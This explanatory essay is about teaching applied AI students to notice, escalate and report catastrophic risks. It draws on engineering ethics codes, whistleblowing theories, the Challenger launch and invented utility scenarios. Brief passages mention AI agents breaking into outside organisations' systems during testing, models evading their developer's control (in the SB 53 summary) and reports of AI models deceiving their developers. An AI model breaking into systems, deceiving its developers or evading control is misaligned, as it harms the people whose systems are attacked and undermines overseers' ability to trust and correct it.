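# Teaching applied AI students to identify and escalate catastrophic risks, and the professional duty to speak up

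## What the training covers and for whom

Applied AI programmes are degrees, diplomas and apprenticeships that train people mainly to build, adapt and deploy AI systems rather than do basic research. Some of those systems could cause very large harm if they went wrong, and the person who tests one, or connects it to a company's equipment, may see the danger before anyone with the authority to stop it. Training for that position covers both the technical skill of recognising the danger and the social skill of getting somebody to act on it. Its ethical basis is the public welfare responsibility, the duty of engineers and computing professionals to put the public's safety, health and welfare first. Universities can teach it in a stand-alone ethics course or in modules within technical courses, an approach called embedded ethics.

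In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), disclosed that AI agents had broken into the systems of real outside organisations during testing. AI agents are systems that take actions through software as well as producing text. In the same year, staff at AI companies publicly called for slower development.

### The programmes and where their graduates work

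The Singapore Institute of Technology runs a three-year bachelor's degree in applied AI that aims to produce graduates competent in "developing, applying, and deploying AI solutions". Students take courses in machine learning, large language models and agentic AI, build a prototype in a team, and spend eight months on a placement in a company. The placement affects when to teach students to raise concerns, since they may well be working on a company's real system before they graduate.

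England has an 18-month apprenticeship in AI and automation at the level of a higher national certificate. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and automation practitioner (level 4)* lists job titles such as workflow solutions assistant and digital operations technician. Apprentices mostly learn to configure and connect existing tools, and learn little about training models. The version log in Skills England's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and automation practitioner* dates the programme's approval to December 2025, so a first full cohort cannot finish before mid-2027.

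The taught master's is at the top of the range. Deakin University's *Master of Applied Artificial Intelligence*, in Australia, teaches students to implement, deploy and evaluate AI systems, whereas a more theoretical degree may concentrate on algorithms and their mathematics. Deakin admits people with a bachelor's degree in any discipline to the full two-year version, so some students will have no background in computing or engineering. Presumably, they will also be unfamiliar with the idea that engineers owe a duty to the public.

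Nobody seems to have counted the graduates of such programmes by type of employer. Deakin says its graduates work in technology, finance, healthcare, government and manufacturing, but gives no shares. OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a report in Fortune (2026) that ultimately relies on two unnamed people. The British government's press release *AI apprenticeship to close digital skills gap holding back millions of workers* uses 158,000 as the starting point for its forecast of jobs directly involving AI. A handful of companies of OpenAI's size seems unlikely to employ more than a small share of the people now in training. Most will probably work for a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system, often one built by somebody else.

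Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an analysis of job advertisements, also found some of the fastest long-term growth in deployment skills, such as cloud services and workflow management. Even a job at a frontier developer can be a deployment job. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found a fast increase in go-to-market roles at these companies. The roles it discusses include the forward deployed engineer, who gets the developer's product working inside a customer's business. The Singapore degree lists that job first among its career options.

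The difference between deployers and developers matters a good deal for course design. A graduate working for a deployer usually cannot retrain the model or look inside it. But she knows what the company has connected it to, who relies on its output, and what happens when something goes wrong, and the developer may know none of this.

### Catastrophic risk and everyday failure

A catastrophic risk is a risk that one event or chain of events will cause very large harm, such as many deaths or damage on the scale of a billion dollars. The threshold for "very large" is partly a matter of choice. California's legislature set one in SB 53, a transparency act for frontier AI developers that took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025).

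The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI legislation, puts the threshold for a single incident at over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. A fall in the value of shares does not count. The risk must be foreseeable, and it must come from what a frontier developer does with a frontier model, which the act defines as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these:

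- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

So the act tests both the size of the harm and the kind of conduct, and a danger can meet only the first test. Suppose a deployer's agent makes an ordinary mistake, well within its permissions, and cuts off equipment that keeps 60 people alive. The harm is above the threshold, but the agent hasn't attacked anyone, helped with a weapon or escaped anyone's control, so on a plain reading the case falls outside the definition. An agent that overstepped its permissions might fall inside it. In their findings, the legislators wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier,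 may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. The act's new protection for employees who report such risks likewise covers only certain staff of frontier developers. For teaching, the two numbers give a useful sense of scale, but the list of conduct would be a poor guide to what a graduate at a hospital or a utility should worry about.

Everyday failures, such as a recruitment tool ranking applicants unfairly or a chatbot giving a customer a wrong answer, differ from catastrophic risks. The law firm Goodwin makes this distinction in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), which contrasts the focus of SB 53 with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

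Some philosophers think drawing the line does harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field of AI safety should include all research that aims to reduce harm from AI, and that people should weigh each effort on its merits instead of treating bias or privacy as marginal. They are writing about a research field, but their objection applies at least partly to a syllabus. A course that taught students to object only to catastrophes would be a bad one. An unfair ranking that affects a million applicants may do more total harm than many accidents, though no single incident comes near the legal threshold. The same defect can also fall on either side of the line, depending on what the system controls. A wrong number that would only waste someone's afternoon in a chat window could poison people if it were used as a pump setting.

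There is still a practical reason to teach the two separately, which is that the evidence for them differs. A team can collect, measure and correct cases of unfair ranking. A catastrophic failure may have no earlier cases to study, so whoever raises the risk has to argue from something that has not happened, against colleagues who can truthfully reply that the system has worked every day so far. Students need practice at making that argument in particular.

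### Five links between seeing a danger and stopping it

To prevent harm, a graduate may have to notice a hazard, judge its severity, tell the team, escalate, and if necessary go outside the organisation. Any of these five steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. In a hypothetical example, an AI agent at a water works controls the chlorine dose by sending commands such as "raise by one step" to a pump. When the pump's confirmation gets lost on the network, the agent sends the command again, and the dose goes up twice.

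A hazard is a state of a system that leads to harm in bad enough conditions. The repeated command is a hazard, even though on most days it adds only a single step, which the next reading corrects. A developer can notice the repetition and think only that the log is untidy.

Knowing about AI risks in general may not help much here. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 people, most of them students in computer science and data programmes at a private American university. Participants rated their concern about twelve named risks, then rated the risk in ten applications, such as a job-matching platform and a diagnostic tool, without being told what might go wrong. Students in AI-related specialisations were more concerned about the named risks, yet saw less risk in the applications and were more willing to adopt them. This is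 consistent with a gap between knowing about risks and recognising them in a particular application. The evidence is thin, though, because only 23 participants came from other programmes, most of the applications were everyday ones, and a low rating is not clearly a mistake when the question has no right answer.

Suppose the developer at the water works does notice the fault. She may still file it as minor, because each extra step is small. To judge its severity, she has to ask what would happen under bad conditions, such as the network being down for an hour while the agent repeats the command every few seconds. She also has to ask whether the pump has a limit of its own that the agent cannot override. The fault is a nuisance if the pump has such a limit, but otherwise it puts a town's drinking water at risk. People also overstate severity, and colleagues soon stop listening to a junior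 employee who calls every bug a disaster.

Now she has checked, and the pump has no limit. At the end of a long meeting she remarks that the retries "might be worth a look at some point", and everyone takes it for a suggestion about tidiness. Her judgement was right, but she did not get it across. Speaking up means telling colleagues or superiors about a concern they may not want to hear, and making them understand that it is a concern. Whether people do it depends partly on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can speak up without being punished or humiliated. Because this belief depends on the team, someone who talked freely in a university project may go quiet in her first job. For the English apprenticeship, the Department for Education lists "confidence in sharing concerns" among the required behaviours, even under pressure to deliver efficiencies. The surrounding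 items are mostly about staff whose jobs automation will change, and none covers what to do when the person who hears the concern does nothing.

Escalation means taking a concern to someone with more authority to act when the first person told cannot or will not deal with it. For example, the team leader at the water works may agree with a developer's concern but have no power to delay the project. The developer feels that she has done her part by telling her boss, and the agent goes live. Often people do not escalate because they do not know who can stop what. At a deployer, the authority may lie with an operations manager or a safety officer whom the AI team has never met, or the fix may have to come from the supplier. Some also fear retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm that someone suffers because they raised a concern. Going over a manager's head makes it more likely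 that somebody will feel provoked.

Most concerns should never need the fifth link, whistleblowing. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who discloses serious wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, typically a regulator and usually outside the normal chain of command. A person can fail at this link by staying silent after every internal route has closed, by going outside too early, or by telling people who can do nothing, for instance in an angry post that gives engineers and inspectors nothing to check. Outsiders depend on insiders for some of what they know about AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a review that California's governor requested, lists whistleblower protections among the key instruments for making the industry more transparent.

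The links come one after another, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. In a made-up example, a hazard needs the first four links, and a graduate notices it nine times in ten, judges it correctly nine times in ten, tells the team clearly three times in ten, and escalates nine times in ten. Her concern then reaches someone able to act about 22 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9). Perfect training in the three strong links would raise this to 30 per cent, while doubling the success rate of the weak one alone would raise it to 44 per cent. Real links are not independent, and a colleague may catch what she misses. But the example suggests that a course designer should find out where students fail before adding hours to what they already do well.

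### The case of the electricity distributor

In this invented example, an electricity distributor, which runs the local lines between the high-voltage grid and people's homes, wants an AI agent to operate the switches that control which lines carry power. A supplier built the agent on a frontier developer's model. A graduate of an applied AI programme, eight months into her first job, is testing it. She is the most junior member of a team of six and reports to the team leader. The distributor has announced that the agent will go live on 1 March, eleven weeks away.

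## When a professional must speak up: the duty, its grounds and its limits

Professional societies have written the responsibility for public welfare into their codes of ethics. The codes that matter most for people who work on AI are those of IEEE, an international association of electrical and electronics engineers; the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018); and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States. All three codes put the public first, but they differ on when the duty to speak begins, whom a member must tell, and what colleagues owe to the person who speaks.

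### What the codes require

The IEEE code has the shortest rule, under which members agree "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". It sets no standard of proof, order of steps or required recipient. A member could therefore claim to have followed it by telling only her team leader or by calling a newspaper.

The NSPE code, last revised in July 2019, requires an engineer to notify her employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate" when somebody overrules her judgement "under circumstances that endanger life or property". This condition suits a senior engineer whose approval a project needs. It is less clear whether it covers a junior tester, because a manager who never asked for her opinion may not have overruled it.

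The ACM code has the lowest threshold, since members must report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm". If the people in charge do nothing, a member may have to "blow the whistle". The code also warns that misguided reports can themselves do harm, so members should assess the situation before reporting. It calls for extraordinary care with machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them often or not deploy it.

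| | IEEE | ACM | NSPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the duty begins | A factor might endanger the public or the environment | Any sign of a risk that might result in harm | Somebody overrules the engineer, and life or property is in danger |
| Telling superiors | Not spelled out | Report the risk, then see whether leaders act | Notify the employer or client |
| Going to authorities | Not spelled out | May be necessary if leaders do not act | Required where "appropriate" |
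| Retaliation | Members must "not retaliate" against people who report a violation | No clause | No clause |

The closest the NSPE code comes to prohibiting retaliation is a ban on injuring another engineer's employment "maliciously or falsely", and a manager could easily deny doing that. The newer code of Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE, 2026) instead requires members to support anyone who has raised a genuine concern that another member broke the rules. It also treats understanding the limits and risks of AI as part of competence. But a code binds only the people who accept it, and a manager tempted to retaliate may not belong to any professional society.

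In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, a predecessor of IEEE, adopted a code that made protecting the client's or employer's interests, rather than the public's, the engineer's first professional obligation. Some executives held a similar view much later. The textbook chapter *Whistle-Blowing* quotes James Roche, a former president of General Motors, who complained that enemies of business "now encourage an employee to be disloyal to the enterprise".

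The wording of the codes has since put more weight on protecting the public. IEEE's 1990 code had members "accept responsibility" for making decisions consistent with public safety. The current code, as revised through June 2020, has them "hold paramount" the public's safety, health and welfare. ACM's earlier code limited the reporting duty to dangers of "serious personal or social damage", and the 2018 version dropped that limit. Loyalty to the employer remains a lesser duty, and the NSPE code still requires engineers to act as "faithful agents or trustees" of their employers.

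Learning the wording of professional codes will not help a student much. In one experiment, reading the ACM code made no clear difference to software developers' decisions. The codes also don't answer the hard questions, such as how much evidence is enough and how much a person has to risk. To answer those, students need to understand why the duty exists.

### Why anyone would owe this

One reason for the duty to speak up is a bargain between a profession and the public. Cleveland State University's *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* explains it with the example of a bridge. Most people who cross a bridge cannot tell whether it is safe, so they have to trust the engineers who designed and inspected it. Society lets such experts set their own standards and discipline each other, and in return they commit to serving the public good. An engineer who knows about a crack and says nothing breaks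 that commitment.

The argument from special knowledge does not depend on a bargain. Whoever tests a system may be the only person who knows what is wrong with it, so if she keeps quiet, nobody else can act. *Leaks, Legislation and Freedom of Speech* makes this point about safety regulators, for whom an insider may be a critical source of information. Its example is Bhopal, India, where gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. The example fits the argument poorly, because workers and a journalist had raised concerns there and the local authority ignored them.

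Everyone also has a general duty to prevent serious harm when they can do so without too great a sacrifice, as when a passer-by can save a child by wading into a shallow pond. Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* gives this duty as the basis of the standard theory of whistleblowing. The duty is limited, because it weakens as the sacrifice required of the rescuer grows.

These arguments apply to different people. The argument from the bargain applies only to members of a profession, while the argument from special knowledge would also apply to a technician who happened to read the test log. The duty to prevent harm applies to anyone in a position to help. The difference matters for applied AI because it is doubtful that applied AI is a profession.

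### De George's conditions and Davis's alternative

The business ethicist Richard De George worked out the standard theory in most detail. He proposed five conditions for going outside the organisation, which TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* sets out for engineering students. In short form, with a name for each, they are:

1. Harm: the organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
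2. Report: the employee has told her immediate superior about the threat and her objection, and has concluded that he will do nothing effective.
3. Internal routes: she has tried the other procedures inside the organisation, or as many as the danger to others and to herself makes reasonable.
4. Evidence: she has, or can get, evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. Success: she has good reason to think that revealing the threat will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost.

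In De George's theory, whistleblowing is permissible when the conditions on harm, reporting and internal routes are met, and obligatory only when the conditions on evidence and success are met as well. Teachers should check that their materials keep this distinction, because some summaries don't. Ethics Sage, for example, presents all five as conditions of permission, which would mean that an employee without good documentary evidence does wrong by speaking up at all.

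The philosopher Michael Davis thinks the standard theory does not fit the facts about whistleblowers. The theory starts from a duty to help others when doing so takes little sacrifice, but whistleblowers usually sacrifice a great deal. It also treats preventing harm as the purpose of whistleblowing, but many well-known disclosures came after the harm or concerned wrongs that caused no physical harm, and whistleblowers often fail to prevent anything.

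Davis's own theory rests on complicity. According to the summary in *Speaking Truth to Power?* (Jing, 2023), a member of an organisation ought to disclose its wrongdoing if that is how she avoids taking part in it. In the full version, the duty applies when she works there voluntarily, her information comes from that work, and the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing to which her work will contribute unless she speaks out. She must also have good grounds for believing this, and it must be true. Suppose a company edits an analyst's test results before showing them to an inspector. The analyst is then part of the deception even if no accident follows, and on Davis's view she owes the inspector the truth even if telling it changes nothing.

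Defenders of the standard theory answer that Davis has misunderstood it. They have a good reply at least about the personal sacrifice involved. De George asks for success "at reasonable cost", so when speaking up would ruin someone, his theory permits her to speak but does not oblige her to. If she speaks anyway, she has done more than she had to, and there is no paradox in that. The point about disclosures that come too late to prevent harm is harder to answer, and the Challenger case shows why.

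### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. The boosters came in segments, and rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between them. After a cold launch in January 1985, Boisjoly found soot where hot gas had blown past a seal. That July he wrote a memo warning Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, that a seal failure could kill people.

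On the evening of 27 January 1986, with near-freezing weather forecast for the next morning's launch, Boisjoly and a colleague argued on a conference call with NASA that the cold made the seals unsafe. Thiokol's engineers wanted to wait until the seals would be at least 53°F (about 12°C), their temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Their evidence was thin, because the company had done almost no testing below 40°F (about 4°C). According to Davis's account, reprinted by Cleveland State University, NASA staff said they were "appalled" by the basis for the recommendation. Lund's boss, Jerald Mason, told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund approved the launch. The shuttle exploded during lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

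Boisjoly had told his superiors in writing and in person, and he had told the customer. On De George's theory, he was probably permitted to go further that night, because he had reported the threat, his management had overruled him, and only about twelve hours remained. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the NASA officials with the final say never learned of the engineers' objection, so there was also someone worth telling. But it is doubtful that he was obliged to go further. Experts who heard the evidence had just rejected it, although they had a schedule to keep and were hardly impartial. A midnight call to a newspaper would probably have achieved nothing, but a call to the right NASA official might have stopped the launch, if Boisjoly had known whom to call and that the official had not heard the objection.

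In Davis's theory, Boisjoly's duty depends instead on whether Thiokol was doing wrong or making a mistake. If its managers risked seven lives to please a customer, that was serious wrongdoing, and Boisjoly's work on the boosters contributed to it. He would then have had a duty to disclose it, however small the chance of success. If they honestly misjudged poor data, he had no such duty under this theory. Reasonable people still disagree about which it was.

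Davis applies the theory to what Boisjoly did after the explosion, when he testified to the commission and gave it his memos. Disclosure could no longer save the crew, so a duty to prevent that harm cannot explain why he should have testified. Davis's explanation is complicity, because by keeping quiet Boisjoly would have helped to mislead the investigation. A defender of De George could say that a false record would have put later crews in danger, and Davis accepts that falsifying such a record is a harm in a sense. Hindsight is a hazard in teaching this material, because students know that the shuttle exploded. Cleveland State University rightly points out that fairness to Lund means judging him on what he knew at the time.

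### A danger without precedent

Suppose the graduate's tests convince her that, in a rare combination of conditions, the electricity distributor's agent could cut off power to a large district in midwinter, killing about 500 people. She puts the chance at one in 100 per year, while the supplier puts it below one in 100,000. No distributor has used such an agent before, so nobody can count past failures to settle which estimate is right. Putting the agent into service would break no law.

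She should certainly tell her team leader. The IEEE and ACM codes both require it, and she has little to lose by doing it. The theories start to matter if the people above her listen, disagree and go ahead.

She can satisfy De George's conditions on report and internal routes by her own efforts. The other three are hard to meet:

- The harm condition is about what a product *will* do. Even by her own estimate, nothing happens in 99 years out of 100.
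- An impartial observer would see two estimates a thousandfold apart and no record of accidents, and might reasonably believe the supplier, which knows its product better.
- Success is doubtful because an inspector who finds no broken rule may have no power to stop the project.

Read literally, then, De George's theory does not even permit her to report her concerns outside the organization. Davis's theory gives her no duty to do so either, as long as the managers have weighed her results honestly. That would change if they hid the results from the distributor's safety staff or told a regulator that testing had found nothing. But the public faces the same danger whether the managers are mistaken or deceptive, so a theory about complicity seems to miss most of what is worrying about an honest mistake.

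One response is to weaken the conditions. "Will do serious harm" could become "creates a serious risk of it", and the evidence would only have to justify an independent check. The reason for doing so is that, with a new kind of catastrophe, the first evidence that convinces everybody may be the catastrophe itself. With 500 lives at stake, the graduate's estimate implies an average of five deaths a year, whereas the supplier's implies fewer than one death in 200 years. That difference is also enough to justify a few weeks of independent testing to find out which estimate is nearer the truth.

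Critics can reply that this covers nearly everything. Even a tiny probability gives a large expected harm if the imagined harm is large enough, and someone can always imagine a larger one. False alarms also hurt people, and TU Delft notes that unjustified whistleblowing may harm the organisation.

The strength of this reply depends on who receives the warning. Suppose 1,000 employees have a serious worry and ten of them are right. A strict standard of evidence lets through two correct warnings and five mistaken ones, while a looser standard lets through eight correct and 200 mistaken. If all 208 go privately to an inspector with the staff to check them, the looser standard is clearly better, because it finds six more real dangers and wastes only some days of checking. If they go to the newspapers, 200 organisations face a false public accusation. The case for relaxing the evidence condition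 is therefore good for confidential reports to somebody who can investigate, but much weaker for going public. It also assumes that the inspector is competent, which may be optimistic when the warning is about AI agents on a power network.

### Is AI work a profession?

People who deploy AI agents don't hold a licence that they could lose for endangering others, as doctors do. One might conclude that the term "professional duty" should be kept for occupations that have earned it.

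Cleveland State University lists three marks of a profession: advanced expertise, self-regulation, and service to an important public good. Applied AI meets these unevenly. A master's graduate may have real expertise, but an apprentice who has spent 18 months learning to connect existing tools has less. AI work on an electricity network plainly serves a public good, but other AI work serves advertisers. Self-regulation is the weakest of the three. ACM seldom tries to expel members, and those it expels can keep doing the same job. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Don Gotterbarn, who chaired the group that wrote ACM's 2018 code, recalled that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the old code, but "it didn't happen a lot".

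One reply is that the codes bind everyone who practises, members or not, because the societies only write down responsibilities that already exist. Cleveland State University takes this view. As an answer to the objection, it is circular because it assumes there is a profession that has those responsibilities, which the objector doubts.

A better reply is that licences matter less than the objection implies. Many American states let engineers employed by manufacturers work without one, and nobody thinks this allows them to keep quiet about a cracked wing. The arguments from special knowledge and from preventing harm apply to these engineers and to AI graduates, whether or not they belong to a profession. A course would do well to base the duty on those two arguments and treat the bargain as one that AI workers have only partly made.

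The lack of a licence does weaken the graduate's position in practice, because she has no signature to withhold. A licensed engineer must not sign plans that break the standards, so she can refuse and point to the rule, and a manager cannot easily bypass her. Some of the distributor's other engineers may be licensed, or may belong to a body with a stricter code than the graduate's. NCEES's *U.S. Codes of Ethics handout 2019* (2019) includes the code of the International Society of Automation, whose members must notify their employer and any other appropriate authority when someone abuses the obligation to put the public first.

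### Heroism, blame and confidentiality

Sources disagree about how much the duty can require of a junior employee. The Cleveland State University chapter compares engineers with the medical staff who risked infection during the COVID-19 pandemic, and concludes that engineers should put safety even above their jobs. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, raises the possibility that whistleblowing is admirable but beyond the call of duty, because employers demote, bully and fire whistleblowers, and some end up in prison. *Don't Blow the Whistle!* goes further and argues that open disclosure to the authorities is usually disastrous for both the whistleblower and the cause. If that is right, De George's success condition will seldom be met, and hardly anyone will be obliged to openly report concerns outside their organization.

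It helps to treat the duty as a matter of degree. For the graduate, telling her team leader means one awkward conversation, so she has very little excuse for not doing it. Taking the matter to someone more senior is riskier, and going to a regulator eight months into her first job could end her career there, unless the law protects her well. Because the duty is to prevent harm when the personal sacrifice is bearable, it weakens as the sacrifice grows. A safety manager with twenty years' standing has a stronger duty than she does, and the ACM code likewise gives leaders a "heightened responsibility".

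On this sliding scale, employers could weaken their staff's duty to the public by punishing people harshly enough. The remedy has to be a duty on employers not to retaliate, so it matters that two of the three codes have no retaliation clause.

A company could also train its staff to speak up and then, after an accident, blame the tester who hadn't. Cleveland State University distinguishes forward-looking responsibility, for what needs doing, from backward-looking responsibility, for what went wrong. The graduate can have forward-looking responsibility without being the main person to blame, because other people chose the launch date, bought the agent and decided how much testing to pay for. At Bhopal the workers had spoken up, and the people who ignored them were at fault.

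Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola give a more thorough answer. As Jing reports, they see whistleblowing as a way for an organisation to correct itself. On this view, a person who reports a fault is often just doing her job, so the organisation must provide a route for reports. Jing objects that this works only where the organisation is already fairly open, and that in a secretive one everything depends on individuals again. Both points belong in a course, since students who hear only about their own duty would have some reason to suspect that the course favours their future employers.

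Finally, the graduate owes her employer confidentiality. The NSPE code forbids engineers to reveal an employer's information without consent unless the law or the code authorises or requires it. The ACM code allows disclosure of information that is evidence of a breach of the law, the organisation's own rules or the code itself, but only to appropriate authorities. The distributor has broken no law, but if it put the agent into service with no plan to reassess risks that nobody can predict, her test records would arguably be evidence of a breach of the code, and the exception might cover her. However, the code cannot release her from her employment contract, and a court might see the matter differently.

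Even a justified disclosure should contain only what the recipient needs. An inspector would need the test conditions, the logs and the supplier's reply, but not customers' addresses. The graduate also should not publish the exact sequence of inputs that makes the agent open the switches, because an attacker could use it.

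## Where the subject is taught in a degree, and what present courses contain

A university that wants its students to know about the duty to speak up, and to be able to act on it, has to find the hours in a timetable that is usually full. Accreditors could force universities to make room by adding the subject to the list of what an accredited degree must teach.

### What accreditors ask for

ABET is the American body that accredits computing and engineering degrees. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025), which apply to reviews in 2026–27, list five abilities that every graduate must have. One is to "recognize professional responsibilities and make informed judgments" on legal and ethical principles. Two others are to communicate in professional settings and to work in a team. The lists for master's degrees and two-year associate degrees are nearly the same. None of the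 lists mentions reporting a danger, or what to do when the person who receives the report does nothing. A programme must show that its students have each ability, but it chooses its own evidence. An exam question about the ACM code and a group project in which nobody disagreed could presumably be enough.

The criteria for bachelor's degrees also require a large project in which students apply "professional dispositions", which ABET defines as "behaviors desired in the workplace". A lecturer could count speaking up as one of these. ABET does not specify who must desire the behavior, though, and some employers value other behaviors more than speaking up.

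ABET has criteria for computer science, cybersecurity, data science and several other subjects, but none yet in force for AI degrees. A draft from October 2025 listed "Ethics and responsible AI" among seven fundamental topics. CSAB, the society that leads on ABET's computing criteria, gives the July 2026 version in *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026). That version renames the topic "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI" and expects graduates to evaluate AI-based solutions, whereas the draft mentioned only designing and implementing them. Adding "evaluate" may matter more than renaming the topic, because it gives lecturers grounds to spend class time on testing systems for dangerous faults. CSAB (2026) expects the criteria to take effect in autumn 2027 if they pass a final vote due on 6 November 2026. Even then, AI students will get less teaching on risk than cybersecurity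 students, whose criteria already require them to apply ideas of risk, adversarial thinking and systems thinking.

Another proposal would define "professional responsibilities" as obligations that professionals express through established codes of ethics. This would make reporting harder to leave out of a programme, because the ACM code includes a duty to report signs of risk. But students would still only have to recognise their responsibilities to meet the outcome. According to CSAB (2026), the final decision will come no earlier than autumn 2027.

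ACM and two other societies published the *Computer Science Curricula 2023* guidelines, which advise departments but do not bind them. According to Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, the guidelines treat society, ethics and the profession as a separate subject area for departments to spread across the curriculum. A department could do this in every course and still never have students practise making a difficult report to a superior. Engineering degrees in Britain come under a different standard, the Engineering Council's AHEP 4, so an applied AI programme seeking accreditation as engineering there has to plan for that standard too.

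Many degrees require little ethics teaching. Dougherty cites two recent counts. Weichert and colleagues found that 33 per cent of 250 computing programmes required a stand-alone ethics course. Barkhuff and Zegura, who also counted ethics taught within technical courses, found that 55 per cent of 100 American bachelor's programmes required some ethics teaching. The samples differ, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how common embedded teaching is. Even on the broader count, though, nearly half of the programmes required no ethics teaching.

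### Four places to put it

ABET names topics and lets each university choose which courses cover them. A university could teach this subject in a stand-alone ethics course, modules within technical courses, an elective on AI safety, or a project or work placement.

A stand-alone course makes someone responsible for the subject and gives students time for discussion, which they seem to need. Cech and Finelli (2025), in *Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs*, found that many of their engineering students struggled at first in discussions because few had taken a course about questions without an immediate right answer. The usual failure of a stand-alone course is that students treat it as an obstacle. In an earlier project, reported in *A graduate-level course module to introduce electrical engineering master's students*, Teanne Davis (not the philosopher Michael Davis), Finelli and Cech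 (2022) asked students where such teaching should go. One feared that a separate seminar would become "just being an annoying class you have to get through to graduate". Making the course optional removes the resentment, but it then misses the students who would never choose it.

Embedded ethics teaches ethical questions alongside the technical material that raises them. This suits dangers like the repeated pump command at the water works, which a student can only see by looking at how the software handles a lost confirmation. Harvard popularised a version in which philosophers and computing staff design short sessions together. Dougherty, who teaches at the United States Military Academy, thinks a lecturer can teach this way alone, by adding ten to fifteen minutes of discussion after a technical result. Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Governance in Higher Education* that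 ethics is most effective when embedded, but they also write that the field lacks robust evidence about which teaching methods work, so their preference needs some caution.

Embedding the subject in technical courses goes wrong when students can't see the connection. In the University of Michigan interview *Educating People-First Engineers*, Cynthia Finelli recalls discussing conflict minerals in a class on electrical circuits. Some students were engaged, while others told her that this was not the place for it. She also expects lecturers to say that they don't know the material and don't have time for it. Escalation is also not a natural topic in databases, statistics or machine learning, so each lecturer can reasonably assume that somebody else covers it.

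Dougherty summarises a review by Aadarsh Padiyath, which found that students resist ethics teaching built on scenarios in which they think they have little power to act. If that is right, a module that only shows students a frightening fault may put them off the subject. Teaching them whom to tell would help make them willing to look for such faults.

An AI safety elective is the one place in a degree where catastrophic risk is almost certain to come up. One learning outcome of the University of Hong Kong's *CCAI9003 Artificial Intelligence* is that students should be able to "communicate effectively regarding core catastrophic risks". They also study safety engineering and complex systems, and read laboratory reports on AI models that deceive their developers. They are assessed through case analysis, issue papers, a design proposal and a group presentation. But none of the four stated outcomes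 covers raising or escalating a concern, and telling a manager that his launch is unsafe is harder than communicating about a risk in a policy brief. Because the course is an elective on AI, it also tends to attract people who already worry about AI.

Projects and placements give students what classrooms lack, such as a deadline and colleagues who want to finish. Kennesaw State University in Georgia planned to start an AI bachelor's degree in autumn 2026 that includes a final project with industry partners and internships for credit, according to CBS News' *Kennesaw State to launch Georgia's first bachelor's degree in artificial intelligence*. However, students encounter serious hazards on such placements only by chance, and a student who does may depend on the same company for a reference or a job. Confidentiality may also prevent her from discussing the case in class.

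Experience alone doesn't teach people what to do, either. Davis and colleagues asked students about past incidents, and one had heard co-workers discuss something unethical. The student didn't tell a manager, assuming the matter would resolve itself, and it became a huge problem for the company.

The four places also make different demands on staff and timetables:

| Place | Cost | Who can teach it |
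|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone ethics course | 14 class hours and two professors in Cech and Finelli's version | An ethicist or social scientist, preferably with an engineer |
| Embedded ethics | From ten minutes to one class session at a time, plus preparation | The technical lecturer, with a philosopher's help if available |
| AI safety elective | A whole course, with 36 class hours at the University of Hong Kong | An AI safety specialist, or a lecturer with guest speakers |
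| Project or placement | Few extra class hours, but a good deal of supervisors' time | Project supervisors and a mentor at the company |

Stand-alone courses can create an administrative problem that is easy to overlook. Erin Cech could not count her course towards her teaching load because it belonged to a different college of the university.

### What studies of syllabuses found

Fiesler, Garrett and Beard studied more than 100 technology ethics syllabuses in 2020 and found that the most common topics concerned law and policy, privacy and surveillance, and the social effects of AI and data science. They also found that teachers varied widely in whether they assessed the ethics at all. In 2019, Saltz and colleagues found ethics-related content in only 12 per cent of technical machine learning courses.

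Brown and colleagues' 2024 review covered 100 publications on computing ethics education up to 2022. Dougherty reports that ethics teaching was concentrated in machine learning, data science, human-computer interaction, software engineering and introductory programming. This partly suits applied AI programmes, which teach most of those subjects. But the studies describe teaching from before AI agents were in common use, and a list of topics can't show whether a week on surveillance, for example, is a lecture or an exercise in refusing to build something.

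*Beyond Prompting* (Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026), a paper for the AI conference AAAI, compares nine newer courses that deal with AI safety, six international and three in Japan. It examines how the courses help students recognise failures, plan and run tests, and argue for remedies. Phan and colleagues call the selection illustrative rather than exhaustive.

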